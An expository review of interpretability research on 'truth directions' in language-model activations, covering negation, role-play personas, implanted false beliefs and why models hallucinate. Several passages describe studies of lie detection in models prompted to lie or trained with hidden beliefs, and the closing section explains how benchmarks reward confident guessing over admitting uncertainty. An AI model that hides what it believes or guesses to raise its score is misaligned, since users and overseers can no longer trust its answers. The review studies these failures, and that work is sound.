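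Lennart Bürger and colleagues replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that truth takes up two dimensions of the activations. Along one of them, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. Again with made-up numbers:

| Statement | Truth value | General dimension | Reversing dimension | Score along (1, 2) |
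|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A probe trained on the two affirmative sentences learns the direction (1, 2), because both dimensions separate them. It misclassifies both negated sentences. A probe trained on all four sentences gives no weight to the reversing dimension and classifies all four correctly.

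Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction taken from affirmative facts scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, so it got nearly all of them backwards. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts.

In the table, the reversing dimension is high when a sentence mentions Paris and France and low when it mentions Paris and Australia, with or without the word "not". A model could produce this dimension just by tracking which words are associated, but to produce the general dimension it would also have to account for "not".

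Poulis and colleagues traced both dimensions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated new true ones from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 it classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It handled both kinds only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction dominated. The two dimensions therefore seem to be a stage in the processing. The model may first represent which words belong together and then compute what the whole sentence means.

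The failure also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to follow instructions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. But some of the failures in Llama 3.1 8B may have occurred only because they read its activations too early, at around layer 12. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or".

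### Counting, arithmetic and different kinds of question

Poulis and colleagues then tried statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on new ones, while a probe trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists, hardly better than guessing. The probes began to fail with lists of three, perhaps because a model can check a two-city list without counting.

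In arithmetic, probes could read truth only in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", sorted the simpler statements about cities into true and false with an average score of 0.96. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these harder questions. A model that has had no chance to write out the steps may not have worked out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, in which case there is no judgment for a probe to find. This can't explain the results on counting, because the score of 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about which longer statements were true. The probe trained on shorter lists failed to detect that information.

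The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also found different directions for different kinds of question. In five models of one to eight billion parameters, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, separately for school science, biology and TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The cosine between any two of the resulting directions was at most 0.31 and usually below 0.17, and they concluded that models have several independent notions of a correct answer.

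"Independent" is too strong, because two random directions in a space of two thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, so 0.31 is a substantial overlap. The science direction also improved two models' choices on biology questions by about 20 percentage points. These results fit better with a proposal by Ying and colleagues, summarised in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), that models have a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones that work only in a single domain.

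### Does the number of dimensions depend on what the model knows?

Vicidomini argues that truth takes up fewer dimensions when a model knows the facts. To test this, Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the direction in which the two sentences' activations differed most. Vicidomini then compared this direction with an ordinary trained probe. If the single direction did nearly as well as the probe, Vicidomini inferred that truth was concentrated in one dimension.

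| Statements given to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single direction | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts that it knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| Facts of which it can complete 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| A mixture of that set and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The gap hardly changes between the first two rows, so variety in the material seems to matter much more than knowledge. Vicidomini also reports that, within each of several model families, the gap shrinks as the models know more, but his figures contain exceptions. Of the two Granite models, the one that knew more had a slightly larger gap, and of the two Gemma models, the one that knew slightly more had the larger gap.

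The trained probe is linear, so it also scores each statement along a single direction. If it sorts statements better than the direction of greatest difference does, then a better direction exists, but this doesn't show that truth needs more dimensions.

These objections do not undermine the finding that both methods separated true from false statements better when the model knew the facts. Within the Qwen family, scores also rose with the share of facts that a model could complete. Both results are what one would expect if the signal depends on the model's knowledge.

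### Familiar wording, probability and common opinion

A probe might succeed because of patterns in the wording of the test statements. Garg tested this by training classifiers on only the words and short strings of letters in each statement, without using a language model. These classifiers did little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's collections, but they were 97% to 99% accurate on comparisons between numbers. A probe's success on new comparisons of the same kind is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

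Wording can't explain how well probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. After training on number comparisons, Garg's classifier sorted Spanish–English translations with 49% accuracy, while the probes reached 97%. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, it got 50% on negated translations, while the probes got 96% in Llama 2 13B and 99% in Llama 2 70B. The probes must have drawn on something the models had learned. So something in a model's activations differs reliably between true and false statements, at least for simple facts.

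A probe trained on too narrow a set of statements can still learn something other than truth. In Llama 2 13B, a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences classified just 7% of "smaller than" sentences correctly, which suggests that it had learned the order of the numbers.

A better alternative explanation is that the probes track how probable a sentence is, since a model's probabilities draw on everything it has learned. "Paris is in France" is true, and it is also more probable than "Paris is in Australia". The results on negation count against the simplest version of this idea. If the signal reflected only how strongly the model associates "Paris" with "France", probes would get negated sentences backwards, which they do in early layers but not in the middle ones.

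A subtler version is harder to rule out. The signal might track how likely a careful writer would be to assert the whole sentence. Careful writers mostly assert what is true about simple facts, so on those facts a signal that tracks this likelihood would look the same as one that tracks truth.

Bao and colleagues grant that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and what people widely accept. Telling these apart requires statements on which they differ, such as popular misconceptions, rather than statements about cities. In three small models, Armstrong and colleagues used a direction found with science questions to choose answers on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. This improved on choosing the most probable answer by only 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction found with 50 TruthfulQA questions improved on it by at least 38 points.

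The activations contain information that separates true answers from popular misconceptions, but a direction learned from ordinary science questions does not capture most of it. Some of the larger gain may come from differences in wording between the test's true and false answers. For most uses of the term "truth direction", the safest interpretation is that the direction tracks what the model's sources treat as correct, which is usually true.

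### When the wording is unfamiliar

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the signal survives changes to a sentence that keep its content recoverable. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated sentences into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated them, switching the labels accordingly. To measure how far a sentence was from familiar text, they used its perplexity,

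exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set of sentences. They were therefore testing whether the information was still there, and not whether an old probe could find it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements in their original form. The scores fell as perplexity rose, as they did on three harder sets of questions and in most of the ten models. They fell even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered the scores more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. Negation had no effect on one kind of probe, which supports the view that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of what they had learned, not because the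 activations lacked the information.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on a superficial resemblance to their training data. Their results do show that the signal depends on more than a sentence's meaning. But people also read less accurately when a text is full of typos, and machine translation can change a sentence's meaning. The decline also varied widely among the ten models, from almost none in Gemma 3 4B to the steepest in Llama 3.1 70B.

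The result for the 70B model may be partly due to the use of a trained probe. A probe trained on a large model's much longer lists of activations may be less reliable on unusual sentences. When Haller and colleagues instead used the probabilities that a model gave to "true" and "false" as answers, which requires no trained probe, larger models were slightly *more* robust.

### Do the activations contain more than the model says?

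If a model's activations separate true from false better than its answers do, the model might contain knowledge that it doesn't express. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found what looks like an extreme case. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed. Half the conclusions did, and the others differed from valid ones by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. It scored 0.90 even when the invalid conclusion used essentially the same words as the valid one.

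But the model's output probabilities also carried much of this information. Even when the model answered "YES", it gave some probability to "NO", and the gap between the two was larger when the conclusion was valid. The gap alone scored 0.89 at distinguishing valid from invalid conclusions. The model always answered "YES" because "YES" was more probable in every case. When Villuri and colleagues required a larger gap before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the probe scored 0.989 and the gap scored 0.980, so reading the activations added almost nothing.

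Armstrong and colleagues argue that activations contain more information about correct answers than the models' outputs reflect. Their method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 59% on school science questions and from 29% to 80% on TruthfulQA. But they compared it with choosing the answer to whose words the model assigned the highest probability, and popular misconceptions are often probable. The gains don't show that the method is more accurate than asking the model directly whether each answer is right.

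Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted whether the answers were correct at least as well as probes did.

Predicting a model's own mistakes is harder than sorting other people's statements. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, such as the kind of question. The paper points out that the activations must encode a refusal to answer because the model itself decides to refuse, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it. This is close to Shanahan's reason for doubting that a model's inner mechanisms can be sensitive to truth. The argument explains why errors can leave no trace in the activations, but some errors could still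 leave one. A model might also change an answer it registers as false, so the mistakes it still makes are likely to be ones it can't detect.

### How far are these models from current ones?

Most of these experiments used small models. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Vicidomini tested none larger than about 3 billion. Bao and colleagues and Haller and colleagues tested models up to Llama 3.1 70B, which is from 2024. The strongest assistants of late 2026 are far more capable, but outside researchers can't train probes on them because their developers don't release the parameters.

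*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) included much larger models, testing 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It compared four ways of detecting lies, two of which used probes. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Together with Bao and colleagues' results on negation, this suggests that results from small models understate how clearly stronger ones separate true from false. Haller and colleagues' results give less reason to expect that sensitivity to wording will disappear in stronger models.

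### When does a signal count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence:* it respects logical relations, for instance by not counting both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity:* it works in the same way across different subjects.
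- *Use:* the model relies on it in producing its output.

Accuracy and coherence come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that neither is enough on its own. Many patterns in a model's activations might fit the true and false labels on a set of statements, and many might satisfy Burns and colleagues' formula for coherence.

The signal for simple facts meets the accuracy standard well when statements are worded in familiar ways. It is moderately coherent. It handles "not" in the middle layers, but for "and" and "or" there is little evidence beyond probes doing better than chance.

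Truth directions do worst on uniformity, the requirement that they work consistently across subjects and contexts. A direction that carries over from sums to cities can still fail on a list of five cities, and a question placed before the statement can change the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. Current probes can't be trusted to do that. Models may still have beliefs, since some theories of belief don't require a single internal representation.

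The evidence on whether models use their representations of truth is mixed. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how models labelled statements. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a truth probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. This links the probe closely to behaviour, but the probe might be detecting which answer the model will give rather than which one it takes to be true.

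To tell these apart, researchers need models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and checked those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both probes did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A method that read only the written reasoning still judged 82% of cases correctly, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

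## Do models keep fiction and role-play apart from fact?

People often say false things without lying or making a mistake, as actors and novelists do. We can test whether a language model can imagine, in the sense of treating content as fictional, by having it play Aristotle and say that the Sun orbits the Earth. If it can, its internal estimate of the facts should not change, much as the children at the pretend tea party didn't expect the "tea" to wet the real table.

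Models learn from a great deal of fiction. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction, according to an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, cited by Roland and So (2026) in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. A sentence from the middle of a novel often looks just like one from a memoir, so a model needs other clues to tell them apart.

### Events that could not happen

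One clue is whether the events are possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four kinds of event, which they illustrate with ways to chill a drink:

- Probable: chilling it with ice.
- Improbable: chilling it with snow.
- Impossible: chilling it with fire, which would break a law of nature.
- Inconceivable: chilling it with yesterday, which makes no sense in any world.

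For each pair of categories, they computed a difference vector from the activations at the full stop, much as researchers compute the simplest truth direction. To classify two new sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along the vector.

Lepori and colleagues compared this method with the probability the model assigned to each whole sentence. To make the test hard, they used new kinds of examples. They derived the vectors for impossible events from violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, but also tested them on violations of biology, such as a baby about to be born with two wings. They designed some pairs to mislead a system that relies on word associations. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, while the same sentence with "traveler" does, even though "microscope" is more closely associated with research.

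In models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors separated every pair of categories in these tests at least as well as sentence probability did. They were less reliable in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in the same order over the course of training, from early layers to late ones, and from small models to large ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

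The vectors also matched people's judgments, including cases where people disagreed. For each scenario, the researchers predicted the share of people who would call it possible, using a formula fitted to people's answers about the other scenarios. These are some of their examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to... | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
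|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The first method had an advantage because it used three numbers per scenario instead of one, but it also predicted better than three random directions did. So the models' activations contain information about what could happen that their sentence probabilities don't show clearly. The largest model had only 13 billion parameters, and stronger models may well separate the categories better.

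Possibility is still different from truth. Most events in most novels could have happened, and chilling a drink with snow is possible whether or not anybody did it. Recognising impossible events can help a model identify a story about a dragon as fiction, but not a realistic story about an invented dentist.

### Places that do not exist

Fiction also names things that don't exist. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but the city doesn't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, classify such statements as neither true nor false of the real world. They also invented names that models were unlikely to have seen in training, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

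To test whether statements like these would change what models say about real places, they put 100 of them at the start of a prompt, then asked 21 models whether a real fact was true, false or neither. After statements about newly invented places, the median model changed its answer on just over half of the facts about cities that it had previously called true. After statements about familiar fictional places, it changed its answer on 27%, and on only 17% when all the statements were correct within their stories.

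Familiar fiction may do less damage because models have learned that it is fiction. Even 17% is a lot for a system that is supposed to keep stories apart from facts, though the count includes answers of "neither" and the prompt didn't say that the question was about the real world. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might reasonably treat the next sentence as part of the same invented world.

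The researchers also trained probes that counted the fictional or invented statements as true, and checked how many real facts the new probes no longer classified as true. The share was below 2% for cities and below 8% for word definitions, the worst of three subjects. Real facts therefore remain easy to separate when someone changes the labels on fiction. But the researchers took the activations for each statement on its own, without the hundred sentences before it, so the result doesn't show what happens inside a model while it reads fiction, or whether its internal estimates stay the same when its answers change.

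Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing this. They trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, using invented entities as examples of "neither". They then gave 12 models sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P was something the probe had classified as true and x was any other statement it had classified as true or neither. One such sentence might be "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India." The stability of P is

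(number of statements x for which the probability of P stays above a threshold) / (number of statements x).

If P stays above the threshold for 880 of 1,000 other statements, its stability is 0.88. Average stability was typically 0.88 for facts about cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts, so most suppositions left most beliefs in place. But these averages mix real suppositions with invented ones, and the threshold could be as low as about one third.

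The researchers then compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model three times on each. The model's confidence changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. So a belief's stability seems to predict how a model will behave, but only weakly.

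### Playing Darwin

In role-play, the model itself asserts the false statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether models' internal estimates of truth move towards their characters' beliefs. The models played ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five typical characters, such as a radio engineer from the 1930s.

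For each persona, they used a language model to write 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They also collected 120 false statements that the person would have rejected, on similar topics. All the statements are false, so a difference between the two sets should reflect the persona rather than whether the statements are true.

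They trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then compared models trained in three ways:

- **In-character answers.** They fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in the persona's voice.
- **Deeper character training.** They wrote a short description of the persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character.
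- **Broad misalignment.** They trained the model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This model had no historical persona.

They also tested how firmly each model held to false claims. In one test, they put a claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

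| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs of the persona's era, but the rise of 0.28 in the third row is for different statements, about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities. The figure of 0.124 may not be strictly comparable either, because the paper also gives it as the gap between era beliefs and other falsehoods at an earlier layer.

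The results in the first row are what one would expect of an actor. The fine-tuned model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but its probe scores for the persona's false beliefs hardly rose. When challenged, it often withdrew a claim without dropping the character. The fine-tuned models stood by 65% of the true statements that their personas would have accepted, compared with 14% of the false ones. Darwin might be expected to give way, since the real one was modest and the prompt described him that way, but modesty alone can't explain why the models gave up false statements so much more often than true ones.

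Deeper character training is harder to interpret. The model trained this way defended false beliefs slightly more often than the misaligned model, though its probe score rose less than half as much. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This could be more committed acting or the start of a change in what the model takes to be true. The smaller rise in the probe score slightly favours acting, but the probe isn't precise enough to show which explanation is right.

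Sturgeon and colleagues also found that role-play affected the probe's scores even when it didn't make false statements look true. When they gave the model only a prompt describing the persona, the raw scores fell for almost every kind of statement, including plain truths. This general drop probably has little to do with truth, because changing the format of a conversation also shifts the scores. But scores for era beliefs fell less than scores for other falsehoods. At one layer, they fell by 0.91 on average, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. The difference was in the same direction for all 15 personas.

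The model might therefore have come to represent the persona's claims as true to some degree, or the probe might also respond to what the persona would say. The researchers tested the second possibility by finding the direction that best separated claims the persona would endorse from those it would reject. This direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that a model can represent what Darwin would have said separately from what is true.

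Another weakness is that the probe apparently scores false ideas higher when they are plausible, as the aether and other era beliefs are. After the model was fine-tuned on in-character answers, these beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1. That was a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model played any character. Plausibility would be expected to raise the scores if the probe tracks what careful writers would assert.

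### When a truth direction flips

Some conversations have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in the answer. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, false answers scored higher along this direction than true ones.

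This direction might have represented the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true answer, since the two are the same in an ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore looked for a direction that separated true answers from false ones both in ordinary conversation and on opposite day, and they found one.

Even the improved direction flipped in other conversations, including one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and one in which it began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. True answers to general science questions still scored higher than false ones, but false answers scored higher on questions about the topic of the conversation. When the researchers had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which copy's turn it was.

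Most of these conversations were scripts that the tested model had not written, but a live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Murray Shanahan, think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. The switching in the argument supports this interpretation, since a change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every turn.

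The flips rule out the strongest version of the claim that models stably distinguish fact from fiction, because no probe in these experiments found a direction that always tracked what was true of the real world. But the flips are selective, as one would expect if the model limited a pretence to the questions it affects. If the model is playing a god, "Are you a god?" has one answer within the role and another outside it, and the activations may reflect the answer within the role. To show that the model keeps the two apart, researchers would also have to find the out-of-role answer in its activations at the same time, which these experiments didn't test.

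Stories had much less effect than roles. After the model apparently wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its scores for questions related to the story hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model, but still much less than in the conversations. So it seems to matter whether the model presents a claim as part of a story or asserts it in its own voice, which is also the difference between imagination and hallucination, though the evidence comes from only two stories.

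A model could keep stories apart from assertions partly by detecting that a text is a story. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found internal components that were more active in story-like passages. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, these components were also more active when the model answered "Write a story about a teacher" than "Write an explanation about a teacher." Switching off a large set of them made the models' writing less story-like. But the researchers measured how strongly a text featured characters, a sequence of events and a vivid world. A true account of a shipwreck can have all of these, so the components may respond to storytelling in general rather than to fiction specifically.

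The flips were strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and slight in the 4-billion version. Three sizes from one family are a weak basis for predictions about current assistants, but the pattern suggests that better models won't necessarily have steadier truth directions, perhaps because they are better at adapting to a role.

### Why did Darwin's beliefs move so little?

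The persona experiments found small changes, while the conversations about chakras and consciousness reversed the scores. This difference may be partly due to where the researchers put the statements. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations while the false statement was in the user's message. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the statement itself. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations in the model's own answer. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they moved the statements into the model's turn, so placement probably isn't the whole explanation.

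The text before the statement may matter more. The prompt for Darwin gave his era, his manner of speaking and the limits of his knowledge, but it didn't argue for the aether. In the conversation about chakras, the model appeared to have spent several turns making strange claims like those in the test. A few general facts about a character may be enough to change how a model talks, while maintaining a particular claim over several turns may also change how the model represents that claim.

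Experiments with implanted beliefs support this explanation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to present the claim in a prompt as convincingly as possible. For most kinds of claim, this was enough to make a standard truth probe classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

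### Pretending and believing

The prompt at first led the model to use the false claims even in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the model often went back to the facts when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, and it often gave up the claims in a debate with another model. Slocum and colleagues conclude that it had not really believed them.

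This is a useful test for pretence, because someone who is only pretending can usually stop when asked. It also shows that a flipped probe reading is poor evidence of a changed belief, since the prompted model could still return to the facts. The model that described itself as a god may also be able to do so.

In their other method, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false claim as true. The resulting beliefs were much harder to shift. The model kept most of them when told that its training had included something false, and in debates it often tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning didn't shift them much either. In one case, a trained Qwen3 32B wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

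Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the false law and the correct one and used one or the other depending on the task, which fits neither ordinary belief nor ordinary pretence.

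Slocum and colleagues then looked for remaining signs that the implanted claims were false by training probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes detected most of the falsehoods. Part of the signal came from features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the artificial documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probes may have picked up traces of that style instead of disbelief.

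The probes could not detect the most plausible falsehoods. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. One claim about earlier events was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. A model can compare such a claim only with other text it was trained on, and here the new documents influenced it more than the old ones did.

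So these models can keep fact and fiction apart much better when they are asked to pretend than after they are trained on false documents. A model that is playing a part can often return to what it learned before, but after enough training on plausible false documents, it has learned the falsehood, and asking it to stop pretending no longer brings back the truth.

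## Why do models hallucinate?

Models can learn falsehoods from false documents in their training data, but they also state falsehoods they didn't learn from any document. In May 2025, the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

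*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate when they lack a fact because the way developers train and test them rewards guessing. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Sceptics instead see hallucinations as the best evidence that a model has nothing in it corresponding to truth.

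### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing only valid statements is harder than sorting valid statements from errors. A language model can serve as a sorter if we accept only the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If that sorter performs badly, the model must also produce errors when it writes.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They test the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid texts drawn as in the training data and half errors picked at random. The sorter accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model and any error-free training data,

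err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the sorter gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts its sorter accepts and how often those texts really occur.

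Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person who does not appear in its training text. With no information, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the whole valid half of the test wrong, which makes err_iiv 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual chance of naming a wrong date is 364/365. Both are about 0.997.

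A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model can have a large δ. If people in the training data always answer questions about birthdays with a date, the model's δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. But pre-training penalises a model for departing from its training text in this way, and so tends to keep δ small. As a result, a pre-trained model invents birthdays even if every sentence it learned from was true.

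How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts seen exactly once. If a reader has seen 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are for people whose birthday came up only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions will be for people who are new to the reader.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. With at least 99% probability,

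err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question was answered only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If sr is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is well calibrated, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. For the capitals of countries, which text mentions constantly, sr is close to zero and the formula predicts no minimum of errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

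References to books and articles fit the statistical account less well. Publications are usually mentioned several times, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They give a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models typically receive such a word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. So even on the statistical account, some errors come from how a model represents information.

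### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. Kalai and colleagues think the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

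p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. With a 1-point penalty, guessing the unknown birthday loses 0.99 points on average.

The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions about facts, many of them obscure. A model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and a second score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

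| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors in all four models, by two thirds in three of them, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, and would also rank GPT-5 well above Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5 gave many more wrong answers.

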